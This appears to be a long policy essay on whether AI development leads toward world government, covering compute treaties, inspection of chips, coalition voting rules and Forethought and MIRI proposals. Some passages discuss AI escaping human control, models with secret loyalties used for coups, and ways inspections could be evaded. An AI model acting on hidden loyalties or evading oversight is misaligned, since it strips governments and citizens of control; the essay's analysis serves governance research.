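In *A Polycentric Approach for Coping with Climate Change* (2009), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom challenged the assumption that a problem with global effects needs a single global solution. The conventional theory predicts that nobody will contribute to a public good unless an outside authority makes them. With Amy Poteete and Marco Janssen, Ostrom reviewed case studies, field comparisons, laboratory experiments and computer models of how people manage natural resources. They found plenty of free riding but also a surprising amount of cooperation. Many groups had made and enforced their own rules, especially where people trusted one another to return a favour.

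Ostrom added that efforts against climate change often have local benefits too. A family that insulates its house reduces emissions and saves on heating. She cited an estimate that measures such as insulation and fuel-efficient cars could reduce families' energy use and emissions by about 30 per cent. Cities and states can therefore begin before the whole world agrees, and learn from each other's experiments. She did not think local action would be enough, and accepted that no country could solve the problem alone.

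Some AI safety measures have similar local benefits. Protecting model weights also protects a company's trade secrets, and testing its products may help it avoid lawsuits. But Ostrom's evidence came mainly from small and medium-sized groups. AI developers are few enough to know one another, which helps, but they can hide their work far more easily than farmers can. A government may also see no local benefit in restraint, because restraint means giving up a lead over its rivals.

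Ostrom's approach has a drawback even for ordinary problems. According to *A Polycentric Approach to Global Climate Governance*, David Held and a co-author complained of "anarchic inefficiency" in climate governance because the many bodies involved were largely uncoordinated. For AI, gaps between authorities matter more than duplication. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that coordination requires attention to the gaps that open when development and use cross borders, but not the same regulations everywhere. France and Japan could test models differently and accept each other's results, but that would not help if a developer could move to a country that tested nothing.

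### More people to restrain

The amount of authority needed to restrain AI depends partly on how many people can build a dangerous system. In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett (2026) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI even if they later agreed that they should. Barnett starts from a proposed agreement that would prohibit training runs above a certain amount of computation. States would gather AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips, and restrict research that made the limit easier to evade.

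This is feasible, on his account, as long as training the most advanced models takes 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips and very few factories make them. But better algorithms keep reducing the computation needed to reach a given level of ability. Estimates of the reduction range from a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Suppose training a dangerous system takes 100,000 chips today. With the same chips and training time, it would take about 1,200 after four years at the slower rate, or about 28 after two years at the faster rate.

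Cheaper or more widespread hardware would add to the problem. Smugglers already move chips without official records, and the number of chips in smaller countries is growing rapidly. Developers are also learning to train one model across several sites, each of which might be too small to attract inspectors. If 50 developers instead of ten could build a dangerous system, and each had an independent 5 per cent chance of a disastrous lapse, the chance of at least one lapse would be about 92 per cent.

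Restraint becomes even harder once a dangerous model exists. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training it, and the weights of the largest openly available models take up only about a terabyte, small enough for a portable drive. Nobody yet knows how to prove to a rival that every copy has been deleted. Barnett therefore classes the creation of such a model, along with progress in algorithms, as almost impossible to reverse, whereas a government that refuses international inspections can later accept them.

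He argues that there may be no recognisable point of no return, so governments should act early. They could track chips, keep chip manufacturing concentrated in a few places and develop ways to monitor data centres, without yet stopping any project. These steps would do fairly little harm if the danger turned out to be exaggerated. But Barnett wants small buyers to rent computing power remotely instead of owning chips, which would let the countries with the data centres cut everyone else off.

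Barnett thinks that while the United States and China dominate AI, they could build an agreement between themselves and bring in their allies, which would fall far short of a world state. If they wait until a few dozen chips are enough, the intrusive global authority that Thiel fears would be much harder to avoid. People who oppose a world government on Thiel's grounds therefore have a reason to support a narrow agreement soon.

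### From undersupply to government

Even if states will provide too little AI safety on their own, it does not follow that they need a common government. They can get most of the research, testing methods and warnings they need through shared funding, common standards and national law. Where compulsion is necessary, they could create a body whose only power was to penalise dangerous AI projects. This body would be a global authority, but it would not be a world government because it could not tax.

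The best case for something stronger than tariffs is that they may not deter the most powerful states. A penalty of 0.8 works in the ten-state example because a state gains only 0.7 by refusing to pay. If a government expected to gain 50 by winning a race to superintelligence, no plausible tariff would stop it. Barnett accepts that in extreme cases an agreement might need the threat of military force. A world government with its own army might make that threat more reliably than a group of nervous allies.

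But creating a world government is itself a public good. Every state would benefit from the safety it provided, and each might prefer the others to give up their weapons and sovereignty first. States can even free ride on others' enforcement of penalties, because trade sanctions usually cost the countries that impose them. Nordhaus chose tariffs partly because, in his model, they benefit the countries that impose them.

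States might still found a world government in a moment of alarm. But the same alarm could also lead them to agree to a treaty limited to AI, with penalties for violations, which would require them to give up far less.

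## Whether AI would concentrate power with or without a world government

A world government might emerge even if states refuse to found one. MacAskill and Hadshar argue in a note for Forethought that the first project to build AGI could become one in practice, even if nobody planned it.

1. Someone must have the final say over what the project's AI obeys, for example when its written rules are unclear or need changing. By default this will be the project's governing board, which will then also control the systems that the AI helps to build.
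2. AGI could do AI research, so it might lead quickly to superintelligence.
3. Superintelligence would give the project a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead in technology and power large enough to dominate the rest of the world, unless others quickly stopped it.
4. The project would then decide what happened to everyone. It might give power back, but nobody could make it.

Such a project might automate more than 99 per cent of the economy, rapidly build an army and disarm other countries without bloodshed. MacAskill and Hadshar call this speculative, and they also describe futures in which competitors soon catch up or AI escapes human control. They claim only that a takeover by the first project is likely enough to plan for.

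The project would meet Koenig-Archibugi's conditions for a state as soon as it chose to tax everyone and make rules for them. It would still lack legitimacy, because having the power to rule would not give it the right to rule. On the republican view, it would dominate people even if it never gave them an order.

The argument that AI would concentrate power assumes that developers can make AI obey them. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) warns that advanced systems will probably have goals of their own, so a country that built them to dominate others might lose control of them.

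### What a three-month lead is worth

The value of a lead depends on how fast AI is improving. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, estimated that larger training runs, better algorithms and improvements after training had the same effect as multiplying the computation behind the best models by more than 30 each year. At that rate, a developer three months ahead of its rival has an advantage equivalent to

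30^(1/4) ≈ 2.3

times as much computation. If progress became ten times as fast and the rival stayed three months behind, the advantage would grow to 30^2.5, or about 4,900 times as much. A lead that hardly matters today could therefore become enormous without getting any longer.

MacAskill and Moorhouse similarly argue that accelerating growth can widen one economy's lead over another even when both follow the same path. If two economies grow at the same constant rate, the ratio of their sizes stays the same. But suppose growth accelerates, so that an economy's size at time *t* is e^(t²), and one country is one unit of time ahead. The ratio is then e^(2t+1), which rises from about 20 at *t* = 1 to about 150 at *t* = 2.

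AI progress has sped up. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that the length of tasks AI models can reliably complete has been doubling about every four months, up from every seven. At the new rate, the length grows about eightfold a year, compared with about 3.3-fold before. By May, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code added to the company's codebase. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors.

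It is less clear how long the acceleration can last. If AI does a share *p* of research work *s* times as fast, and people do the rest at the old speed, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Under Amdahl's law, the work that AI does not speed up limits how fast research as a whole can go. If AI did 90 per cent of the work 100 times as fast, research would go only about nine times as fast, and no further increase in AI's speed could raise that figure above ten. An intelligence explosion therefore requires AI to take over nearly all of the work, including the choice of what to study.

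Anthropic tested part of that ability on 129 occasions when its researchers had taken a wrong turn. A judging model, which was given the outcome of each session, rated the best Claude model's suggested next step above the human's choice 64 per cent of the time. On another 127 occasions, when the human had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20 per cent of the time. Models could already correct many mistakes last spring, but good researchers still had better judgement. Chips, electricity and slow experiments could also limit progress after AI had taken over the thinking.

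Some researchers expect no explosion. In Scientific American, Mark Riedl of the Georgia Institute of Technology accuses the big AI companies of jumping on a "hype train", and Giansiracusa, another sceptic, expects progress to continue but doubts that self-improvement will make a major difference. Anthropic has a commercial interest in making its models sound momentous. But the acceleration is already considerable, and the argument about a world government depends on whether that acceleration continues once AI development no longer requires human researchers.

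### How close the rivals are

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared models whose weights anyone can download with the best public closed models, counting the days since a closed model had reached the same scores. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when it came out in November 2026 and 93 days behind by 3 December, when the best American open model was 177 days behind. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Tom's Hardware) reports that the Chinese lag of three to six months might grow to nine, because the United States has made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips and to train their models on the outputs of American ones.

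On the index that Tom's Hardware cites, Anthropic leads, and OpenAI, Google and Meta all score above the best Chinese developer. An American company's closest rivals are therefore mostly other American companies. Competition among them makes it harder for one company to dominate the world, but it would do little to restrain the American government if the government took control of all these companies.

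These comparisons cover only models the public can use, and Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. A project in an intelligence explosion would have good reason to keep its best model secret, so public rankings would be least reliable when the size of the lead mattered most.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that AI might give its owner a decisive advantage over countries that have only today's systems, but not over a rival one step behind. The rival might also steal the leader's model weights. On a five-level scale of computer security, the paper puts AI companies at about level two or three and says quick fixes are very unlikely to raise them to four or five.

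### From better AI to control of the world

A country cannot defeat an army just by having a better AI model. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) distinguishes "subnuclear dominance" from a "strategic monopoly". A country with subnuclear dominance could, for example, destroy a rival's electricity grid with an AI cyberweapon, but the rival could still retaliate with nuclear missiles. A country with a strategic monopoly could also neutralise the missiles.

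Only a strategic monopoly would clearly produce a world government. With subnuclear dominance, the leading country could bully most of the world, but if it tried to tax Russians, Russia could threaten to destroy its cities. To remove that threat, an AI project would need something like near-perfect missile defence or a way to disable every launcher, including those on submarines. Superintelligence might design such things quickly, but factories would still have to build them, and the project could hardly test them in secret against Russia's arsenal. The project might instead persuade or manipulate governments into giving way, which would need less hardware.

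Other countries would have time to react during this period. The leader would still need foreign chip-making equipment, and MacAskill and Hadshar think that other countries might obtain a copy of the model by threatening to withhold that equipment or go to war. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) warns that governments which expected a rival's AI to destroy their country might even accept a risk of nuclear war to prevent it. According to NDTV's *Despite Warnings Global AI Development Is Racing On*, President Trump told AI leaders that "whoever wins AI, wins". If enough governments agree with him, they could start a war over a decisive advantage even if no country was going to gain one.

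### Soldiers, officials and workers

AI could also concentrate power within one country, even if no one had a lead over the rest of the world. Even a dictator depends on many people who can refuse to help. In August 1991 a group of Soviet hard-liners tried to seize power, but commanders refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. In 1920 soldiers captured Berlin for Wolfgang Kapp, but his government lasted less than a week because officials ignored its orders and workers went on strike.

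Robots and AI systems that obeyed a ruler could replace the soldiers, police and civil servants he depends on. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe an automated army and police force that suppress every uprising, and an automated civil service that never resigns in protest. A ruler whose income came from automated factories would also have less reason to keep people educated, healthy or content, since he would no longer need their labour or taxes.

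A 2025 Forethought report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examines how AI could lead to a coup. A head of government could order military AI that obeyed him rather than the law. A developer could hide a secret loyalty to himself in a model, sell it to the armed forces and wait until they depended on it. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to plan, hack and design weapons better than anyone who might resist. The report recommends training AI to refuse to help with coups, checking models for hidden loyalties and giving several institutions access to the best systems, so that a parliament, for example, could use AI as good as the president's to examine his actions.

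Foreign competitors offer little protection against a coup of this kind. A president could take over the United States with loyal AI even if China were only three months behind in AI, because he would need to overpower Congress and the courts, not the Chinese army.

Automated soldiers could make recovery from tyranny as unlikely in a single country as it might be in a world state, even if the country had free neighbours. This weakens the argument that states should stay separate because national tyrannies tend to end. Separate states would still have an advantage if those neighbours stayed free and could help, but avoiding a world government would not be enough to prevent lasting tyranny.

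### Regimes that do not change their minds

Lock-in means a situation that becomes practically impossible to reverse. Caplan, writing before modern AI, thought the main danger to a totalitarian regime was a secret sceptic near the top. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest a regime could save a copy of a perfectly loyal AI model and keep replacing its workforce with new copies. Lie detection and constant surveillance might expose any remaining human sceptics.

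In a world of many states, a regime that never updated its AI would fall behind its rivals. It could update the AI, but each new version might be less loyal. A world government would not have to take that risk, so it could probably lock in its power more easily than a single country could.

MacAskill and Moorhouse describe two ways in which rapid growth might lead to a world government. One country or coalition might become stronger than everyone else combined, or the major powers might agree to stronger common institutions to manage new technology and avoid a race. Agreement is far better, but an agreed constitution could also last too long. For example, the American constitution of 1789 protected slavery. If incorruptible machines had enforced it exactly as written and blocked every amendment, its original compromises might still be in force.

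The same methods could protect freedom. Military AI might refuse every unlawful order, including an order to change its own rules. Two countries might also verify that each had programmed its automated forces to keep a treaty. In both cases someone has to decide what the AI should do when the law is unclear, and whoever decides has the kind of control that MacAskill and Hadshar's argument starts from.

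### A company, a government, a coalition or the UN

MacAskill's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026) compares an international coalition with three alternatives. The table draws on that comparison and on his note with Hadshar.

| Who runs the project | Case for it | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Private companies under regulation | Several can compete, and their government can overrule them | Companies race each other, or one chief executive makes the AI obey him |
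| One government | It can act quickly, and an elected one has more legitimacy than a company | One leader controls both the AI and the army |
| A coalition of democracies | Members can restrain one another, and a larger lead gives them time to pause | Slow decisions, leaks and the exclusion of most of humanity |
| A body led by the United Nations | It has the most legitimacy and is the likeliest to include China | Deadlock in the Security Council and concessions to authoritarian governments |

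A company is the least likely of these to become a world government, because its own government starts with far more power and can take the company over. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. The order shows that a government can still control access to a leading company's product, but the government might not notice a hidden loyalty in a model it uses itself.

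Government control removes the danger that a company's chief executive will rule the world, but no higher authority could take the project away from a president, as a government could from a company. *Thoughts on AGI and world government* concedes in a footnote that governments have fewer checks on them than companies, so a government-led project might concentrate power further.

A coalition would be harder for one leader to capture than a project run by one country, but also harder for outsiders to resist. It would have more military power than any member alone, it could include the whole chip supply chain, and it would leave fewer countries outside to oppose it. MacAskill and Hadshar, who prefer a coalition, acknowledge this. A coalition is therefore more likely than a single-country project to become a world government, and it is an improvement only if it is much less likely to become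 an autocracy.

A UN-led project would include nearly every country. If each major power had a veto, none could easily use the project against the others. But a veto could also stop the project from responding to an emergency. Some of the governments with a veto would already be autocratic, and they might agree to let each ruler use the AI against his own people.

### If the leaders fail together

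The 0.16 per cent figure for a coalition of four leaders depends on the assumption in *Thoughts on AGI and world government* that the leaders' inclinations are independent.

Now suppose that half of each leader's 20 per cent chance of seeking autocracy comes from a shock common to all of them. There is a 10 per cent chance of an event, such as a war, that turns all four towards autocracy at once. Without it, each leader independently seeks autocracy with probability *q*. To keep each leader's total at 20 per cent,

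0.1 + 0.9*q* = 0.2, so *q* = 1/9

The chance that all four seek autocracy is then

0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)⁴ ≈ 0.1001

or about 10 per cent, which is more than 60 times the original figure. Adding members hardly helps. With eight leaders the independent model gives about 0.0003 per cent, but the common shock keeps the true figure at 10 per cent. Even if only a tenth of each leader's risk came from a common shock, the chance for four leaders would be about 2 per cent.

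A common shock could make all the members fail at once. After a terrible AI accident, every member might support emergency powers and then fail to end them. The members might also all use military AI from one company that had hidden the same loyalty in every copy. In a comment on the note, Ebenezer Dukakis raised the possibility of correlated failures and argued that people often agree more with like-minded foreigners than with their political opponents at home. A single movement might therefore win power in several member countries within a few years.

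The risk also builds up as leaders change. If each term brings new leaders with the same chances, the probability of at least one bad term over five terms is about 67 per cent for a single leader. For four leaders, it is 0.8 per cent if they are independent and 41 per cent with the common shock.

The common shock could make a coalition more likely than one government to produce an autocratic world government. Suppose, for illustration, that a project run by one government has a 10 per cent chance of becoming a world government, and one run by a coalition has a 30 per cent chance. The chance of an autocratic world government is then 10% × 20%, or 2 per cent, under one government. Under the coalition, it is about 0.05 per cent if the leaders are independent, but 3 per cent with the common shock.

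The model is too pessimistic in one respect. Four leaders who each want to be dictator have conflicting aims, since only one of them can rule the others. Forethought expects members to demand checks and balances because each will fear that another will disempower it, and that fear would persist even if every leader were a would-be tyrant. The coalition is in most danger from events that give its leaders a common purpose. Different suppliers, separate intelligence services and elections in different years would make it safer, but the calculation includes none of these.

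The risk of autocracy also depends heavily on the voting rule. MacAskill argues that the median leader of a group of democracies is less likely to want autocracy than a leader chosen at random. If the nine founding members he proposes have equal votes, and each leader has an independent 20 per cent chance of wanting autocracy, the chance that at least five want it is about 2 per cent. That is much lower than the 20 per cent risk with one leader, but about 12 times the risk with four leaders who must all agree.

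### Would power spread anyway?

AI might instead spread too gradually for anyone to gain a decisive advantage. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) compares this possibility with the Industrial Revolution, whose technologies took time to spread through economies. A country could gain more by using AI well throughout its economy than by inventing it first. This seems plausible for economic gains, because hospitals, courts and factories take years to reorganise. Slow adoption offers less protection against weapons or coups, because a small group can use a new hacking tool without waiting for the rest of the economy.

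Open models could also spread power. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) found that two Chinese open models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, could do many of the coding and agent tasks that had made Anthropic so much money. A government cannot easily take such a model back once people have downloaded it, so journalists and opposition parties could keep using it after a coup.

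People would still need chips to run an open model. A ruler with a million chips and a dissident with one may have the same model, but the ruler can run a million times as many copies. If progress became very fast, an open model only three months old might also be thousands of times weaker than the ruler's newest system. Open weights would also give many more people dangerous abilities, which is what worries Barnett. Open models are therefore a useful protection against concentrated power while progress stays near its present pace, but a much weaker one during an intelligence explosion.

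Another reader of *Thoughts on AGI and world government* proposed that governments train AI on many small computers with many owners, so that no single group could control it. That would spread the computing power as well as the model. It would also make training much harder to inspect, and the owners would still need a way to check that nobody had secretly trained the AI to serve a particular person or group.

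### Creating the danger by centralising

The United States could merge its leading AI projects without a new law, according to *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025). Under the Defense Production Act, the president may be able to make companies accept government contracts and to control who receives essential supplies. This could effectively ban large training runs elsewhere in the country.

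Such a merger would create some of the danger that MacAskill and Hadshar want to manage. Several American companies are now close rivals, and any of them could expose or outcompete another that tried to seize power. The merger would put all their chips and researchers in one project, under a single command and months ahead of every foreign competitor.

The usual defence is that a large lead leaves time for safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024) that democracies in a close race would have to abandon caution, and that only American leadership could realistically stop superintelligence from spreading. Forethought likewise wants a coalition to have at least a short monopoly, because a developer without competitors could pause for some months at a critical point. Such a monopoly helps if the main danger is a careless race, but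 makes matters worse if it is a coup. A project that paused for safety would still hold all the power when it resumed.

Limiting the speed of AI progress might reduce both dangers. In a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors. In the earlier calculation, a three-month lead amounted to a factor of 2.3 at the old pace and 4,900 at ten times that pace. Slower progress would therefore make any lead less decisive, without putting every project under one authority.

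But a country that slows down also gives its rivals time to catch up, and Amodei accepts that democracies can slow down only as far as their lead over China allows. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian reports asking people in Washington how large that lead would have to be. None had a clear answer, although evaluations had put Chinese models months behind throughout the previous year. If no lead feels large enough, the United States will keep trying to extend its own, and other countries will have more reason to fear that it wants to rule them.

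## What powers the proposed international AI bodies would have

A government that fears falling behind in AI might slow down if it could check that its rivals were slowing down too. Some proposals would create an international body to make those checks. Others would have many countries build AGI together, so that none had to win a race. The proposed powers range from holding meetings to recommending military attacks on data centres. One can compare the proposals by who would make the rules, inspect, enforce, build the AI and vote, and by whether members could leave.

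The legal scholar Matthijs Maas doubts that a single blueprint could suit a technology that changes so quickly. Chesterman (2026) reports in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, a review of Maas's *Architectures of Global AI Governance*, that Maas sees a collection of overlapping institutions that can experiment and learn from one another. Chesterman objects that Maas uses the word "we" more than 400 times, although the people who could act belong to a few governments and companies that may not want the same thing. The objection is a useful test for any design, because any design will need some way to restrain the United States, China and a handful of companies.

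### A framework convention

States that sign a framework convention first agree on general aims and how they will meet. They later add protocols with specific duties, which each state may accept or refuse. The Vienna Convention of 1985, for example, did little by itself to protect the ozone layer, but the Montreal Protocol added limits on the chemicals that damage it two years later. An AI convention might begin with a duty to report accidents and later add protocols on computer security and limits on training.

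Such a convention has weak powers, because each state mostly inspects and punishes its own companies and can leave after giving notice. But the Montreal Protocol lets a two-thirds majority that includes most of the richer members and most of the poorer ones speed up cuts in chemicals it already covers, and the decision binds members that voted against it. A similar rule could let states lower a limit on AI training as algorithms improve, without negotiating a new treaty.

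A convention binds companies only through national law. Chesterman points out that in the Global Digital Compact of 2024, United Nations members committed to making their digital laws comply with international law but only "called on" technology companies to respect human rights. A convention suits common testing standards but works much less well for restraint, because restraint depends on the weakest member, and the state most eager to build a dangerous system could refuse to join the protocol that forbids it.

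### An inspection agency

Many proposals would copy the International Atomic Energy Agency. A treaty bars most countries from acquiring nuclear weapons, and the agency agrees the details of inspection with each country. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of more than 700 declared facilities, 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals, in which the agency also relies on satellite images and documents from its members' intelligence services.

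An AI agency could similarly count chips and check what they were being used for. Its board could report a violation to the Security Council, where the United States and China have vetoes. The agency would have no army, no power to tax and no AI project of its own, and national courts would try anyone who broke the rules. If the treaty followed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, a country could leave on three months' notice.

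### What inspectors could check

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart 2024) examines how countries could check where AI chips are, whether known chips are being used for a large training run, and whether a developer has tested the model it claims to have tested.

The simplest way to locate chips is to send inspectors to count them and install cameras. Chips could also prove their location by answering signals from servers around the world. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. The chip would sign its answers with a secret key, but a smuggler who extracted the key could have another device answer instead.

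It is harder to check what the chips are doing. The operator could keep a register of every job, and inspectors could rerun some of the jobs on computers that both sides trusted. Suppose a data centre has *N* chips, each performing *r* operations a second, and inspectors cannot account for a fraction *u* of what they did in time *T*. A hidden training run could then use up to

*u* × *N* × *r* × *T* operations

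An H100, a widely used AI chip made by Nvidia, can perform about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second in training. If inspectors accounted for 99 per cent of what 100,000 of these chips did in a month, the other 1 per cent could still supply

0.01 × 100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 2.6 million ≈ 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations

That is more than twice the 10²⁴ limit in Scher and colleagues' proposed superintelligence ban, but only about 0.25 per cent of the 10²⁷ at which MacAskill would require permission. A stricter limit therefore needs much more thorough inspection.

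Inspectors could also restrict the connections between chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. A chatbot's answer takes up a few kilobytes, whereas chips that train a model together have to keep exchanging updates that may be as large as the model. Slow connections would let operators run a chatbot on the chips but make it impractical to use them in a large training run. Inspectors would need access to the building but not to the operator's code.

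Most of the other technical methods need years of research. For example, special hardware could let one country test another's model without seeing its weights, but present chips may not be secure enough against a determined government. Scher and Thiergart think that physical access can often make up for missing technology, so governments could make inspections less intrusive by funding the research early.

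How intrusive inspections would be also depends on whether a dangerous model already exists. To prevent new training runs, inspectors would have to watch data centres and chip factories. This has a precedent in the two resident inspectors that American regulators keep at every commercial nuclear power plant. To prevent people from misusing an existing model, inspectors would have to find every copy and perhaps monitor what users asked it, which would be much closer to the surveillance Thiel fears.

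### A ban on superintelligence

Scher and colleagues, who work on technical governance at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), have drafted a treaty that would forbid building superintelligence until people know how to do so safely, which might take decades. The treaty would limit the number of operations in a training run.

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No oversight |
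| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Inspectors must approve the run, which may use only listed techniques |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine |

The computing limits are low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s could perform 10²² operations in about a week but would need two years to perform 10²⁴.

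Limits on computation would not be enough if algorithms kept improving. Scher and colleagues assume the slower of the rates Barnett gives, a threefold improvement each year. At that rate, a model that 16 chips now take two years to train would take them about nine days after four years of progress. The draft therefore also restricts research that would make general AI more capable or much cheaper to train. National agencies would punish offenders, and American and Chinese officials could interview researchers and place auditors in high-risk organisations. This may be practical because the leading companies have only about 5,000 technical staff. But the draft would also forbid people from teaching or publishing prohibited research, which restricts their freedom more than a limit on owning chips does.

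Maas is sceptical of banning techniques, because many have both harmful and harmless uses, and prefers to focus on what AI systems can do. Scher and colleagues would prefer this too, but point out that nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

An Executive Council would govern the treaty. Its only members at first would be the United States and China, each with a veto. The director of a technical body could change the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. The Council could also amend the treaty for every member, so two governments could change the rules for most of the world's countries without their consent.

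The vetoes also weaken inspection. If the Council agrees to a surprise inspection of a suspected site, the country must let inspectors in within 24 hours. But the Council decides by consensus, so the United States and China could each block an inspection of its own sites. Each would still have inspectors at the other's declared facilities and could spy on the other, but surprise inspections matter most at undeclared sites.

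Any member with credible evidence that a project was aimed at superintelligence could, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb it, even in a country that had never joined. The other members would promise not to retaliate, and the Council would review the attack. If the consensus rule applied to the review, the United States or China could veto a finding against itself. A member could leave on 12 months' notice, but it would have to surrender or disable its larger groups of chips first, and other countries could still attack it later.

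Scher and colleagues admit that some of these powers could help an authoritarian government. They reply that without a treaty, perhaps one to ten people would control superintelligence. This is a good reason to prefer the treaty to a race, but it does not show that two governments need so much discretion.

### MacAskill's Intelsat for AGI

MacAskill would let one international project build what MIRI's draft forbids. He calls it "Intelsat for AGI", after the organisation that created the first global network of communications satellites. Forethought published the plan in January 2026 as unfinished work, and MacAskill expects many of its details to be wrong.

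The project would have nine founding countries. Five of them, the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, already share intelligence. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are important to the supply of chips. MacAskill leaves out Taiwan, despite its chip factories, to make it easier for China to join later. Other countries and very large companies could buy shares.

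The project would hire one or more AI companies and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times as large as the companies would otherwise attempt. Members would ban anyone else from training a model with more than 10²⁷ operations unless the project approved the run and checked that the model could not do much AI research by itself.

Non-members that also kept to the limit and did not attack members would be "in good standing". They would get cheap but restricted access to the project's AI and a share of the profits, and they could trade in AI products. They would also get promises of respect for their sovereignty and of a fair share of newly valuable resources. Members would exclude all other countries from AI-related trade.

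The United States would hold 52 per cent of the shares and the other eight founders 15 per cent between them. Countries in good standing would receive 10 per cent, half divided equally and half by population, and the project would gradually sell the remaining 23 per cent. Per person, the United States would hold more than 100 times as much as the countries outside the founding group, although it would have to pay for its shares.

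Votes are proportional to shares, so with 52 per cent the United States could make ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions include which company builds the AI, what principles the AI must follow, when to deploy it, which countries are in good standing, and any change to the treaty. These need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of six of the nine founders. The United States could block any of them, because the other members have only 48 per cent of the votes. But it could not make one alone, since it would need another 14.7 per cent of the votes and the consent of five other founders.

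This calculation assumes that every share carries a vote, but companies' shares would carry none. If companies bought the whole 23 per cent, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5 per cent, just over two-thirds. The proportion would be the same before the project had sold any of those shares. If the shares reserved for countries in good standing carried no votes either, the United States would have 52 of 67 votes, or about 78 per cent.

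Only the rule about six founders would then restrain the United States on major decisions. MacAskill includes that rule in his proposal but omits it from the draft treaty in his appendix, so under the draft the United States might be able to change the treaty alone. If the treaty instead required two-thirds of all shares, including those without votes, and only the founders could vote, their combined 67 per cent would barely be enough. Almost any founder could then block a major decision.

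MacAskill adds technical protections in case the United States, which would host half the project's computing power, tries to seize the project. If possible, the model's weights would be encrypted so that six founders had to cooperate to unlock them. One way is to hide the key as a value on a random curve, a polynomial of degree five, and give each founder a different point on it. Finding the key would take six points, since any five are compatible with every possible key.

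This would protect a stored model well, but someone has to decrypt the weights to run it, and a government that controlled the data centre might then copy them. All the founders' leaders would therefore also have kill switches for the data centres. If each could use a switch alone, one frightened government could shut down AI that hospitals everywhere relied on. Soldiers who had seized a data centre might also be able to remove its switch. Chips would be harder to defeat if they stopped working unless enough founders kept sending them signed messages.

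The treaty would be temporary. Members would have to agree on permanent arrangements within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. The draft has no provision for what happens if they fail to agree and no procedure for leaving.

### How far the original Intelsat supports the plan

The United States has accepted a similar bargain before. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how Congress committed the country to an international satellite system in 1962 and the first members signed an interim agreement in 1964. The United States started with 60.1 per cent of the votes, and its share could never fall below 50.5 per cent. Important decisions needed another 12.5 per cent, so at least some European countries had to agree.

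For some decisions, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 per cent if members still disagreed after 60 days. That was exactly the combined share of Canada, Australia and Japan, so Europe could delay these decisions but not block them. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously. The satellites reached every continent by 1969, and a permanent agreement capped the American share at 40 per cent from 1973.

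This is good evidence that a leading country may share control of a strategically important technology and keep a promise to renegotiate. But American negotiators expected their technological lead to shrink, so they were giving up influence they thought they would lose anyway. A country with AGI might expect its lead to grow. The United States also could not have used satellites to overpower the other members.

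Intelsat is weak evidence that one project can keep control of a technology. The Soviet Union started a small rival system in 1971, and domestic and regional systems followed. These rivals were harmless, but MacAskill wants his project to have at least a short monopoly. The comparison understates the allies' influence in one respect, because Forethought notes that the United States depends on them more for AI than it did for satellites. This may change once the United States has enough chips or can make its own.

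### Open global investment

Nick Bostrom thinks setting up a new organisation of governments could take too long. Under his proposal for "open global investment", companies would continue to develop AGI, but people and governments anywhere could buy their shares. Some shares might carry more votes than others, and no country could own more than a set proportion, perhaps 20 per cent. Each company's home government would regulate it and promise not to seize it. Rival governments could then hope to profit from the company's success and would have less reason to sabotage it.

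Bostrom argues that this would be fairer than a project owned by the American government. Americans are about 4.2 per cent of humanity. If they held equal stakes and nobody else had any, the world's Gini coefficient for ownership would be 100 − 4.2, or about 96. He estimates that the coefficient for company shares in general is 90 to 92. The difference is small, and people outside the United States with no savings would have no vote under either arrangement.

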